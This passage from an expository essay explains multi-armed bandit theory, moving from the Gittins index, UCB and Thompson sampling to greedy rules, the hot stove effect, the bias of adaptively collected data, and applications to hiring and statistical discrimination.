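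Maximizing the charges paid to the casino makes sense because they are only a way of measuring how good the options are. They turn a problem about uncertain rewards into one about sorting numbers that the gambler can see.

### The conditions

Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, call the result perhaps the most powerful in the bandit literature. They state it for independent options and geometric discounting over an infinite horizon. It is easy to see where the proof uses these requirements and two others.

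The options must be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about another. Two drugs that act on the same receptor would break this condition, because a success with one would raise the estimate for the other. The second drug's charges would then depend on how often the gambler had played the first. An option must also stay the same while the gambler isn't choosing it. If a supplier improved while working for someone else, its index would change without the gambler trying it, and the gambler could profit by waiting.

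Under geometric discounting, each round counts for the same fraction of the round before it. The relative weights of the remaining rounds therefore never change, and an option's index changes only when someone tries it. With a fixed last round, the index can fall as the end approaches even if nobody tries the option. In the four-round example, the break-even rate for the untried option is 0.616 with four rounds left, 0.591 with three, 0.556 with two and 0.5 with one. A decision-maker can still find the best policy by working backwards from the last round, but comparing the options' separate indices is no longer guaranteed to give it.

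Finally, the decision-maker must trust the prior. Suppose the familiar option succeeds 60 per cent of the time and γ is 0.9. The untried option is worth trying under a flat prior, which gives it an index of 0.703, but not under a narrower Beta(8,8) prior, which gives it an index of 0.545. The theorem guarantees the best average result over cases drawn from the prior, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the prior is wrong, however precisely the index is calculated.

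Clinical trials are the standard illustration of the theory, but Villar and colleagues reported in 2015 that no trial had used it. *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-Arm Clinical Trials* lists some practical obstacles. The theory assumes an endless supply of patients, requires doctors to see each patient's outcome before treating the next, and does not allow randomization. The index policy also gives few patients the treatment that seems worse, which is good for the patients but severely reduced the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real difference between treatments, in Villar and colleagues' simulations.

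The choice of discount factor may matter less than it seems. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* simulated one trial setting and found no significant difference in patients' outcomes across discount factors from 0.9 to 0.995. The choice might matter more in a trial with a different number of patients or treatments.

Outside these conditions, people can still use the idea behind the index. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, recommend comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one, even where doing so is no longer provably optimal. They describe several such problems in which the resulting policies perform well. They also warn that small changes to the problem can make the theorem's proof fail.

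### Settling on the worse option

A policy that makes the best use of information doesn't necessarily find out which option is best. Suppose again that the familiar option succeeds 60 per cent of the time, γ is 0.9 and the decision-maker has a flat prior for the other option. If the first trial of the other option fails, its index drops from 0.703 to 0.500. The decision-maker then returns to the familiar option permanently, because neither index will change again.

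After that single failure, the abandoned option still has a 16 per cent chance of being the better one. If its true success rate is 0.8, the first trial fails one time in five. Later runs of bad luck can also lead the decision-maker to abandon it, and the total chance of abandoning this much better option is about 28 per cent, according to Weber's table.

Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who learns how demand responds to price only from sales. With a limited set of possible prices, a seller who follows the optimal policy will not always discover the true demand, and may settle on the wrong price. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found under more general conditions that the decision-maker's beliefs eventually settle, but not necessarily on the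 truth. In some of their cases, complete learning is optimal. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, link incomplete learning to discounting in problems where the Gittins index gives the optimal policy.

Leaving after one failure is optimal, given the prior and the discount factor. More trials would sometimes reveal a better option, but on average they would give up more reward than they gained. A more patient decision-maker is less likely to abandon a better option. At γ = 0.99, the index after one failure is 0.70, so the decision-maker tries again. Two failures at the start would bring the index below 0.6, but an option with a true rate of 0.8 has only a 4 per cent chance of starting with two failures.

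Anyone who objects that the decision-maker may settle on the worse option is in effect rejecting discounting. Villar and colleagues point out that average regret vanishes in the long run only if the decision-maker keeps sampling every option forever, including those that look bad. Part of the harm from that policy falls on patients treated early, and the discounted objective gives their outcomes more weight. The right objective depends on how much the later rounds matter, which can't be decided mathematically.

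### Pandora's box

In all these examples the decision-maker collects a reward in every round. Exploration can also be worthwhile when there is only one reward to collect, if the decision-maker can look before choosing. The economist Martin Weitzman modelled this as the Pandora's box problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes and pays a fee for each one they open. The searcher can stop at any point and keeps only the best prize found.

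In Scully and Terenin's example, the searcher already has a prize of 10. One closed box contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Another contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Opening either box costs 1.

Opening a box is worthwhile here because a searcher who finds it empty still has the 10. Opening the even-odds box and then stopping yields ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 − 1 = 11 on average, and doing the same with the long shot yields 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 10.6. Both are above 10, even though the average contents of each box, after the fee, are worth only 7 − 1 = 6 for the even-odds box and 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 for the long shot. A searcher who could open only one box should take the even-odds one.

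The index gives a different order. A closed box's index is the prize in hand, G, at which the searcher would be indifferent about opening the box, because the expected improvement on G equals the fee. For the even-odds box, ½ × (14 − G) = 1, so G = 12. For the long shot, 0.2 × (18 − G) = 1, so G = 13. An open box's index is its prize. The searcher always goes to the box with the highest index, and stops as soon as the best prize in hand is higher than every remaining index. Here, the searcher opens the long shot first, then the even-odds box if the long shot was empty.

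Both orders are possible to check by listing what the boxes might contain. The payoffs in the table are net of fees.

| Even-odds box | Long shot | Probability | Long shot first | Even-odds box first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 18 | 0.1 | 17 | 13 |
| 14 | Nothing | 0.4 | 12 | 13 |
| Nothing | 18 | 0.1 | 17 | 16 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | | | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The long shot's advantage comes mainly from the case where both boxes contain prizes. A searcher who finds the 14 first will stop and miss the 18, because a one-in-five chance of gaining another 4 isn't worth a fee of 1. The difference between the two orders is only 0.1 here, but Scully and Terenin cite examples where looking one step ahead does worse than the index by an arbitrarily large amount.

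Weber shows that this is a bandit problem. Opening a box is like trying an option for the first time and receiving a negative reward, and keeping the prize is like choosing that option in every later round for a steady income. The information from opening a box improves only the later choice of which prize to keep, but that is enough to justify the negative reward.

Only prizes better than G enter the calculation, so the index doesn't depend on how bad the other prizes are. If the long shot held a debt of 50 instead of nothing, its index would still be 13, because the searcher could leave the debt in the box. This holds only if the searcher can look before choosing. If the searcher had to choose a box unopened and keep its contents, the original boxes would be worth 7 and 3.6 on average even without the fee, and the familiar 10 would be the best choice.

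## Optimism as a rule for choosing

The Gittins index requires a prior and a discount factor, and its guarantee depends on both. A decision-maker who has neither can use the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which ranks each option by the highest success rate that is plausible given its record. An option can rank first because it has done well or because it has been tried only a few times, so the decision-maker needs no separate instruction about when to explore.

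The rule grew out of a cruder one. The National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024), a memoir of the statistician, describes his 1952 proposal for choosing between two options. The decision-maker chooses the option with the higher average so far, except in certain rounds set in advance, when they choose the one with fewer trials. These rounds become rarer over time, so the average payoff approaches that of the better option. But a fixed schedule tests the worse option as often when it is far worse as when it is nearly as good, and the best schedule depends on the success rates the decision-maker is trying to learn.

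*Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) gives a rule that uses the data to decide when to try each option. The rule compares the options, in turn, with the current leader. The decision-maker tries the option being compared only if its upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's estimated average, and otherwise chooses the leader again.

Lai and Robbins also proved that some exploration is unavoidable. If a rule's regret grows more slowly than every power of the number of rounds, whatever the true rates, then over a large number of rounds T it must try an inferior option at least about ln T / D times. Here D measures how easily the option's results can be distinguished from those of the best option. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.8, D is 0.105, so the worse option needs about 88 trials in 10,000 rounds. The rule that Lai and Robbins proposed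 achieves this minimum in the long run.

Their confidence bounds were hard to calculate. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a much simpler rule called UCB1, which assumes only that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The decision-maker tries each option once and from then on picks the one with the highest value of

average + √(2 ln t / n),

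where n is the number of trials of that option and t is the number of trials of all the options together.

Option A has 54 successes in 90 trials and option B has 7 in 10, so t is 100. A's bonus is 0.32 and its index is 0.92. B's bonus is 0.96 and its index is 1.66, so UCB1 picks B, even though shrinkage put A slightly ahead. If B's average then fell to 0.50, the rule would return to A after about 45 more trials of B. If it stayed at 0.70, the rule would return to A after about 165.

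UCB1 explores a lot because its bonus comes from a very cautious bound. At t = 100, the chance that an option's average falls short of its true rate by more than the bonus is at most one in a hundred million. Auer and colleagues also tested a version with a smaller bonus that depends on how variable the payoffs are. It gives A an index of 0.71 and B 1.04. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their simulations, but they could not prove a bound on its regret.

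The bonus also grows slowly while an option goes untried, because t rises and n does not. UCB1 therefore returns to every option eventually, whereas a Gittins index stays the same until someone tries the option again.

### Why the rule works

Suppose every option's true rate is below its upper confidence bound, as it nearly always is. If the option with the highest bound is the best one, choosing it loses nothing. If it is inferior, its bound must be well above its true rate, and choosing it loses some payoff but adds a trial to its record. As the trials accumulate, its bonus shrinks and its average settles near its true rate, until some other option has a higher bound.

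The proof by Auer and colleagues turns this into a limit on the number of bad choices. Let μ* be the best option's success rate, μ the rate of an inferior option, and Δ = μ* − μ the gap between them. Let c be the inferior option's current bonus. UCB1 can pick the inferior option only if at least one of these is true:

1. The best option's average is below its true rate by at least its own bonus.
2. The inferior option's average is above its true rate by at least c.
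3. The gap Δ is smaller than 2c.

If all three were false, the best option's index would be above μ*. The inferior option's index would be below μ + 2c, which is at most μ*, so the rule would choose the best option.

The first two conditions are unlikely to hold. By a standard inequality, the average of *n* payoffs between 0 and 1 errs by *a* or more in a given direction with probability at most e^(−2na²). Substituting the bonus for *a* gives a bound of 1/t⁴. The proof allows for all the combinations of trial counts that the two options could have reached by round *t*. There are at most t² of these, so the chance of either error in that round is at most 2/t². Summing over all rounds shows that these errors cause at most π²/3, or about 3.3, bad choices on average, however long the decision-maker continues.

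The third condition becomes impossible once the inferior option has had 8 ln T / Δ² trials, because its bonus is then at most half the gap. The expected number of times UCB1 picks it in T rounds is therefore at most

8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

Each of these choices loses Δ on average, so the option adds at most 8 ln T / Δ + 4.3Δ to the regret.

With rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the bound allows about 1,850 bad choices in 10,000 rounds, and a regret of about 370 successes. That is about twenty times the 88 bad choices that Lai and Robbins showed to be necessary. In a million rounds, a hundred times as many, the bound allows about 2,770 bad choices, only about 50% more. A more complicated rule in the same paper, UCB2, reduces the leading term by a factor of nearly 16.

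### A bound for unknown gaps

The logarithmic bound is not useful when the gap is small. For a gap of 0.05 over 10,000 rounds, it caps bad choices at about 29,500, which is more than the number of rounds. But each bad choice also loses less when the gap is small, so choosing the worse option in every round would lose only 500 successes.

With two options, regret is therefore at most the smaller of ΔT and 8 ln T / Δ + 4.3Δ. This bound is highest when the two limits are about equal, at Δ ≈ √(8 ln T / T), because a wider gap is easier to detect and a narrower one makes each wrong choice less harmful. The bound is then about √(8T ln T). For 10,000 rounds, the worst gap is about 0.086 and the bound is about 860 lost successes.

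The argument extends to K options by choosing a threshold for the gap. Options with gaps below the threshold together lose at most the threshold times T, and each of the others loses at most about 8 ln T divided by the threshold. With the best threshold, the total loss is at most about √(32KT ln T).

Unlike the logarithmic bound, this gap-free bound contains no unknown quantities, so the decision-maker can calculate it before starting. With two options, the average loss per round is at most 0.086 over 10,000 rounds and 0.011 over a million. The average loss tends to zero whatever the true rates are, and the proof uses no prior.

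### Acting on optimism without believing it

B's index of 1.66 is a score for deciding what to try next, not an estimate of its success rate, which can't exceed 1. B's shrunken estimate is still 0.567, so someone planning for its next hundred trials should expect about 57 successes.

One argument among effective altruists blurs this distinction. A far-sighted Bayesian values an action for what it would teach as well as for its immediate payoff. The UCB rule approximates this behaviour, takes little computation, and is optimistic. The conclusion is that people who want to capture the value of information should be optimistic about their own impact.

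Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* gives the premise about UCB some support. It proved that a class of rules based on upper confidence bounds is optimal in the long run from both Bayesian and non-Bayesian points of view, and the rules also did well in simulations of moderate length. But this result is about which option to choose. The far-sighted Bayesian chooses B while believing that its success rate is about 0.567, and counts the value of learning separately, so the comparison gives no reason to believe that the rate is higher.

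General optimism wouldn't even lead to the right choices, because adding 0.2 to every option's estimate leaves their order unchanged. UCB1 explores because it gives larger bonuses to options with fewer trials. A charity that is optimistic about a programme it has run for twenty years is inflating the estimate that should get the smallest bonus. The rule also depends on seeing results. If a charity can't measure what a programme achieves, running it for longer won't bring an inflated estimate down. The argument does support trying uncertain programmes that might be excellent, provided the charity measures the results and gives its donors the shrunken estimate in the meantime.

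Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores without a bonus. In each round, the decision-maker draws one success rate for each option from that option's posterior and picks the option with the highest draw. An option's chance of being picked equals the probability that it is the best. With the Beta(10,10) prior, Thompson sampling would have about a 44 per cent chance of picking B next, whereas UCB1 would certainly pick it. Thompson sampling requires a prior, but like UCB1 it rarely picks clearly inferior options.

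### Poor options that teach the most

Both rules pick only options that might turn out to be the best. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, show how much reward this can lose when one option carries information about others. In their example, one of K options gives a reward of 1 every time and the rest give nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A further option gives 1/2 if the first option is the good one, 1/4 if the second is, 1/6 if the third is, and so on. This further option can never be the best choice, but trying it once identifies the best one.

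With K = 100, an optimistic decision-maker tries the hundred candidates one at a time and fails 49.5 times on average before finding the good one. Someone who starts with the revealing option loses less than 1 in total. Even a decision-maker who ignored the value of information would do better than the optimist, because the revealing option has the highest expected payoff in the first round (0.026, compared with 0.01 for each candidate).

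Their second example resembles a search for one active ingredient among 1,024. The decision-maker can test any equal-parts mixture, and a mixture that contains the active ingredient gives a smaller reward the more ingredients it has. Only a pure ingredient can be the best choice, so UCB and Thompson sampling test only pure ingredients and may need over a thousand trials. Testing a mixture of half the remaining candidates each time finds the active ingredient in ten trials.

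Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, weighs expected loss directly against information gained. For each option, the decision-maker squares the expected loss in the current round compared with the best option, then divides by the expected reduction in uncertainty about which option is best, measured in bits. They choose the option with the lowest ratio, or randomize between two options if that gives a lower ratio. In the first example, each of the hundred candidates has a ratio of about 12. The revealing option has a ratio of about 0.14, because one trial of it resolves all 6.6 bits of uncertainty.

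An older method, the knowledge gradient, also values information about other options, but only by how much an observation would improve the next choice. It therefore assigns no value to one more trial of A or B, which couldn't change that choice. Russo and Van Roy describe a case in which this method never tries an unfamiliar option, however many rounds remain, because no single success could make that option look better than the known alternative. Information-directed sampling avoids this error by valuing any reduction in uncertainty about the best option, even when the next choice would stay the same.

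In simulations of several standard bandit problems, information-directed sampling had lower regret than both UCB and Thompson sampling. But it requires a prior and can take a lot of computation when there are many options.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, found the same failure in the linear bandit, a very common model. Each option has known features, and its average payoff is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. In a small example of the kind they study, the options have two features, with true weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

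| Option | Features | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.99, 0.02 | 0.99 |

To settle on the first option, the decision-maker must establish that w₂ is below 0.5, because above that value the third option would be better. Each trial of the second option measures w₂ directly but loses 1. The third loses only 0.01 per trial, but w₂ affects its payoff so weakly that it takes 2,500 trials to learn as much as one trial of the second. Learning the same amount from the third option therefore means losing 25 times as much. By Lattimore and Szepesvári's formulas, the lowest possible regret over many rounds is about 8 ln T with all three options available, and 200 ln T without the second.

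An optimistic rule stops picking the second option too early. Once w₂ is clearly below 1, that option can't be the best, so the rule gathers the remaining evidence from the third. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason. As the third option gets closer to the first, the regret of an optimistic rule can exceed the minimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

Both methods are still close to optimal in the worst case over all possible weights. Lattimore and Szepesvári's result also concerns very long horizons, and they describe their own optimal strategy as naive. However, *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports simulations with these same features for several sizes of gap. Its proposed methods did much better than linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, and one of them came close to information-directed sampling.

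### When no bonus is needed

The greedy rule always picks the option with the highest current estimate. It can settle permanently on a bad option, as in Foster and Rakhlin's example of an option that fails on its only trial. But deliberate exploration also has drawbacks. Giving a patient the treatment that looks worse puts that patient at risk for information that mostly benefits later patients, and a shopping site can't force customers to try products with no reviews. Under some conditions, the greedy rule explores enough by accident.

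One such condition is that the circumstances vary. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) considers decisions such as choosing between two drugs for patients who differ in age, weight and medical history. The doctor gives each patient the drug that looks better for that patient. If the patients are varied enough, a drug the doctor underestimates will still look better for some of them, and their results will correct the estimate. Bastani and colleagues prove that regret then grows only logarithmically, the slowest possible rate.

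The condition, called covariate diversity, requires each drug to look better for a steady share of patients, whatever the current estimates are. It fails if one drug could look worse for every patient, for instance because the estimates include a fixed benefit that is the same for all patients. The doctor might then stop using that drug. Without the condition, or with more than two options, the greedy rule still succeeds in some cases, but its average regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

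A decision-maker usually can't tell in advance whether the condition holds, so Bastani and colleagues propose starting with the greedy rule, testing whether the estimates are improving as fast as they should, and exploring deliberately only if they aren't. *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit* (Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) presents another method that detects favourable circumstances and then acts mostly greedily. Such circumstances seem to be common. In a comparison by Bietti and colleagues, cited by Bastani and colleagues, the greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of other methods on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

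A large number of options can have the same effect. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems where the number of options is at least the square root of the number of rounds, such as 100 options in 10,000 rounds. With 1,000 options in the same 10,000 rounds, UCB spends a tenth of the rounds trying each option once, then keeps returning to options that are unlikely to be the best.

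The greedy rule drops an option as soon as its average falls below another's. With few options, it may drop the best one after an unlucky start. But if there are many options and their success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about five in every hundred succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. Some of these will probably avoid an unlucky start, and the greedy rule ends up with one of them, which may not be the best option but is nearly as good.

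When the number of options is very large, Bayati and colleagues recommend picking a random subset and applying the greedy rule to it. For options that either succeed or fail, they prove that this method achieves the best possible rate of regret, up to logarithmic factors. Their guarantee for other payoffs is weaker, although the method beat every alternative in their main simulations. The method relies on near-best options being reasonably common. In *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jedor and Louëdec (2021) reach similar conclusions and find that the greedy rule's theoretical disadvantage shrinks further over shorter horizons.

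With a fixed set of options and unlimited rounds, the greedy rule usually fails. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out exactly when it fails in problems where the decision-maker knows how the options' payoffs may be related. The greedy rule succeeds, as does any reasonable method, if learning an inferior option's true payoff is always enough to show that it is inferior. For example, if two success rates must add up to 1, learning that one is 0.4 shows that the other is 0.6, so the first is inferior.

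Otherwise there is what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, an alternative set of payoffs in which an option that is actually inferior keeps its true payoff but is the best available. The greedy rule then has some chance of choosing the inferior option forever. That chance may be very small, but they find that decoys exist in almost all linear bandits where the circumstances don't vary.

Options A and B have this problem. Suppose A's true rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.65. Trials of A could never reveal that B is better, because a rate of 0.60 for A is just as compatible with a rate of 0.50 for B. A greedy decision-maker who starts from the shrunken estimates, 0.582 for A and 0.567 for B, would begin with A and switch to B only if A had a bad enough run. By a random-walk approximation, the chance of never switching is about 40 per cent.

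## Why overestimates are corrected and underestimates persist

The greedy rule corrects some mistakes and preserves others. Suppose option A has succeeded in 54 of its 90 trials and has a true success rate of 0.60. Option B has succeeded in 7 of its 10 trials, but its true rate is only 0.50. A greedy decision-maker who goes by raw averages picks B. After a dozen or so more trials, B's average drops below A's, and by then the mistake has lost the decision-maker little more than one success.

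Now suppose B's true rate is 0.70, but it succeeded in only 5 of its first 10 trials. The decision-maker picks A and almost certainly never tries B again, because A's average has less than one chance in a thousand of ever falling below 0.50. B's estimate is wrong by 0.20, as before, but this time the decision-maker loses an average of 0.10 successes in every later round, or 100 in a thousand rounds. An exploration bonus protects against this lasting mistake but makes the temporary one more frequent.

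### The hot stove effect

The organization theorists Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They suggest that people and organizations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change simply because they repeat what has worked. The usual explanations appeal to character or culture.

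The effect appears even in a small example. An option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true mean is 0. Someone tries it once and tries it again only if the first result was good. Half the time the first result is −1, and the estimate stays there. Otherwise, the second trial brings the estimate to +1 or 0 with equal chance, which is 0.5 on average. The final estimate therefore averages ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0.5 = −0.25. This is below the true mean because only a good first result leads to a second trial, which tends to bring the estimate back towards 0.

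The effect grows if the person can keep returning. Suppose the alternative is a safe option that always pays 0, and the person stays with the uncertain option until its average falls below 0. Half of people leave after one trial, 75 per cent have left by the ninth and 92 per cent by the ninety-ninth. Everyone leaves eventually, and their final estimates average −0.57. People would appear to become more cautious with experience, even though the two options are equally good and nobody dislikes risk.

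The web page *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, cites experiments by Erev and colleagues in which risk taking declined with experience. It also cites work by Fetchenhauer and Dunning on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who wrongly distrusts a stranger avoids dealing with them and so never discovers the mistake. Dittmar and Duchin found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. That fits the hot stove effect, but these executives may also have learned something true about debt.

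Other people can help correct an underestimate. A boss may assign a task that an employee has been avoiding, or a friend may insist on a second visit to a restaurant, and the person then gets a result they would never have sought on their own.

Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when a poor estimate leads to fewer trials rather than none. In the +1 or −1 example, suppose a good first result leads to three more trials and a bad one to only one more. A good first result then makes up a quarter of the final average and a bad one makes up half, so the estimate averages ½ × 0.25 + ½ × (−0.5) = −0.125.

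Denrell also finds that most Bayesian learners underestimate an option's expected value. This is consistent with the earlier point that posterior means are right on average, because overestimates and underestimates cancel across all the success rates in the prior, though not at each one. If an option succeeds exactly half the time, and learners with a flat prior stay with it as long as their estimate is at least 0.5, they all eventually leave with an estimate below 0.5. But if the true rate were 0.1, a learner who left after one failure would have an estimate of 0.33, which is too high.

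### Two biases at once

Returning only to options that seemed good makes estimates too low on average, but picking the option with the highest estimate has the opposite effect on that option's estimate, which is known as the optimizer's curse. If two options each pay +1 or −1 with equal probability and each is tried once, the better result is +1 three times in four and −1 otherwise. The chosen option's estimate therefore averages 0.5, although both options are worth 0.

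Both biases can affect the same decision. The table compares three ways of testing the two options before picking the one with the higher average.

| Trials of each option | Average estimate of each option | Average estimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | +0.50 |
| Two | 0 | +0.38 |
| A second only after a good first result | −0.25 | +0.19 |

With selective return, the decision-maker still overestimates the option they pick, but by only half as much as with two trials of each option. Their estimate of the rejected option averages −0.69, so they would be badly wrong about that option if they assumed that all their estimates were too high.

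### Two theorems on adaptive data

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the downward bias is very general. Their theorem covers any rule for choosing the next trial from earlier results, as long as it meets two conditions:

1. If the rule would pick an option with a given average, it would also pick that option with a higher average, the same number of trials and the same results for the other options.
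2. If the rule doesn't pick an option, that option's results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

Under these conditions, the expected sample average of each option after any fixed number of rounds is at or below its true mean. The two are equal only if the option's own results don't affect how often the rule picks it. The greedy rule, Thompson sampling and lil' UCB (a version of UCB for identifying the best option) all meet the conditions. With only two options, the first condition is enough.

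Three trials are enough to produce the bias. Two options that either succeed or fail get one trial each, and the third trial goes to the one with the better result, or to the first option if they tie. If the true success rates are 0.7 and 0.6, Nie and colleagues' formulas give estimates that are too low on average by 0.063 for the first option and 0.036 for the second. So the better option can be underestimated more, even though it gets more trials.

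Exploration reduces the bias. Nie and colleagues simulated three options over 500 rounds. The bias in the best option's average soon disappeared under lil' UCB, but it levelled off below zero under the greedy rule, because that rule can settle on an inferior option only while the best option's average is too low. The inferior options could remain underestimated under both rules, but less so under lil' UCB.

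This theorem applies when the analyst fixes the option and the stopping time in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) separates three decisions that may depend on the results: which option to try next, when to stop, and which option to report.

- If better results lead to more trials of an option, and the other two decisions don't depend on the results, the option's average tends to be too low.
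- If better results lead to an earlier stop, and the other two decisions don't depend on the results, the average tends to be too high.
- If better results make the analyst more likely to report an option, and the other two decisions don't depend on the results, the reported average tends to be too high.

The proof needs only the further mild assumptions that every option the analyst might report has a finite mean, a finite expected number of trials and at least one trial.

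The effect of stopping can be large. Someone who tries an option until it first succeeds and then calculates its success rate will get 0.69 on average if the true rate is 0.50.

For an option fixed in advance, Shin and colleagues also give the exact bias:

Bias = −Cov(average, number of trials) / E[number of trials].

In the first hot stove example, the person makes 1.5 trials on average, and the covariance between the average and the number of trials is 0.375. The formula gives −0.375/1.5 = −0.25, as before. The bias is negative because options with high averages get more trials.

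Lil' UCB uses the results for all three decisions. It tries promising options more often, stops when one option's trials reach a set multiple of all the others' combined, and reports that option. These decisions bias the averages in opposite directions, but Shin and colleagues prove that the reported option's average always tends to be too high. They call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, who might assume that a winning option's average is a cautious estimate and then get less than they expected. When they wrote, researchers did not yet know whether other methods for finding the best option share this upward bias.

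### A test in hiring

Employers seldom find out how the applicants they rejected would have done. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested whether an exploration bonus could help a large American company decide whom to interview. Their data cover 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of applicants on their résumés alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

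Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the applicants the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Both estimated the chance that an interview would lead to a hire. A standard supervised learning model picked the applicants with the highest estimates, while a UCB rule added a bonus for applicants whose characteristics were unusual in the data so far. Each algorithm then selected as many of the 39,947 later applicants as the recruiters had, and updated its estimates after every hundred applications.

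The company had not interviewed everyone the algorithms picked, so many outcomes were missing. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

1. They looked only at applicants whom the company had interviewed. Both algorithms' scores predicted whom it went on to hire, while a model of the recruiters' preferences did not.
2. They estimated the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar characteristics. This works only if recruiters weren't acting on information missing from the data, which is plausible because they never met the applicants and saw little more than the algorithms did.
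3. They used the fact that the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and that some screeners were more lenient than others. Among borderline applicants, whom only a lenient screener would have let through, those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to end up with a job.

The hiring yields in the table are the share of interviews that lead to a hire. The yields for the two algorithms come from the second method, and those for the recruiters come from the company's records.

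| Who chose | Hiring yield | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised learning | 32% | 4.2% |
| UCB | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms did far better than the recruiters, but the exploration bonus didn't raise the yield. Li and colleagues suggest that exploring may have led the UCB rule to pick weaker candidates, especially early on. The first method slightly favoured the UCB rule. Among interviewed applicants whom only one algorithm placed in the top quarter, the company had hired 14 per cent of the UCB rule's picks and 10 per cent of the supervised model's.

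The test also limited what the UCB rule could gain from exploring. The algorithms could learn only from applicants they selected whom recruiters had also interviewed. If the UCB rule selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only 5 of them, it learned from those 5. It also started with two years of data, which left less to discover, and had only sixteen months to benefit from what it learned. In a separate simulation where applicants' prospects changed over time, Li and colleagues found that algorithms that explore learned about the changes more effectively.

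The study is therefore better evidence that exploration can sacrifice little than that it improves results. It does suggest that the recruiters were overlooking many good applicants. A company that never interviews such people cannot discover this from its own hiring records.

### Groups that employers rarely hire

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models how an underestimate could persist across a labour market. In each round a new firm hires one worker from a pool of majority and minority candidates, and later firms see how skilled that worker was. Firms predict skill from characteristics such as exam scores and references. They estimate the relationship separately for each group, because the same reference letter may mean different things for different groups. The two groups are identical, and no firm is prejudiced. But each firm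 hires only once, so it gains nothing from exploring and picks the candidate with the highest predicted skill.

If each pool contains one candidate from each group, the market corrects its underestimate of the minority group. Eventually the majority candidate is weak enough that a firm hires the minority candidate despite underrating the group, and that hire's performance improves the estimate. Bastani and colleagues found the same accidental exploration among varied patients. Total regret over N rounds grows roughly in proportion to √N, so the average regret per hire tends to zero.

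Unequal numbers can prevent this. Komiyama and Noda prove that if each of N rounds has one minority candidate and more than log₂N majority candidates, there is a substantial chance that no firm hires from the minority again after an initial sampling phase. Their proof assumes a single measured characteristic. For 1,000 rounds, log₂N is about 10. The chance that ten majority candidates are all below the median is 1 in 1,024, or about once in 1,000 rounds, so in nearly every round an underrated minority candidate competes with someone who looks at least average. For a million rounds, about 20 majority candidates are enough.

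Their simulations are consistent with this. Firms rarely stopped hiring from the minority when there were two candidates from each group, but they did so increasingly often as the number of majority candidates rose to 10, 30 and 100.

One remedy is for the government to pay the exploration bonus as a subsidy. A firm that hires a candidate receives the difference between the candidate's upper confidence bound (UCB) and estimated skill, so firms follow the UCB rule out of self-interest. Komiyama and Noda also propose a cheaper version, which ends the subsidy once firms have enough data that the ordinary variation among candidates leads them to keep exploring without it.

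Another remedy is the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League introduced for hiring senior staff. In the model, it requires every firm to interview at least one candidate from each group. If interviews are informative enough, a minority candidate can then overcome a low initial estimate. But the rule sometimes takes an interview from a stronger majority candidate, even after firms have learned that the groups are equal. In simulations, using the rule for 100 rounds and then dropping it gave lower regret than keeping it.

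In the model, a group can remain underrated without prejudice or any real difference in skill, but the model can't measure how much actual discrimination arises this way. It also assumes that firms share every result, and Komiyama and Noda note that underestimation would be more severe if firms shared less.

### When more trials don't correct the estimate

The argument for exploration depends on a second trial exposing an overestimate. This can happen only if the decision-maker survives the trial, sees its result and attributes it to the right cause.

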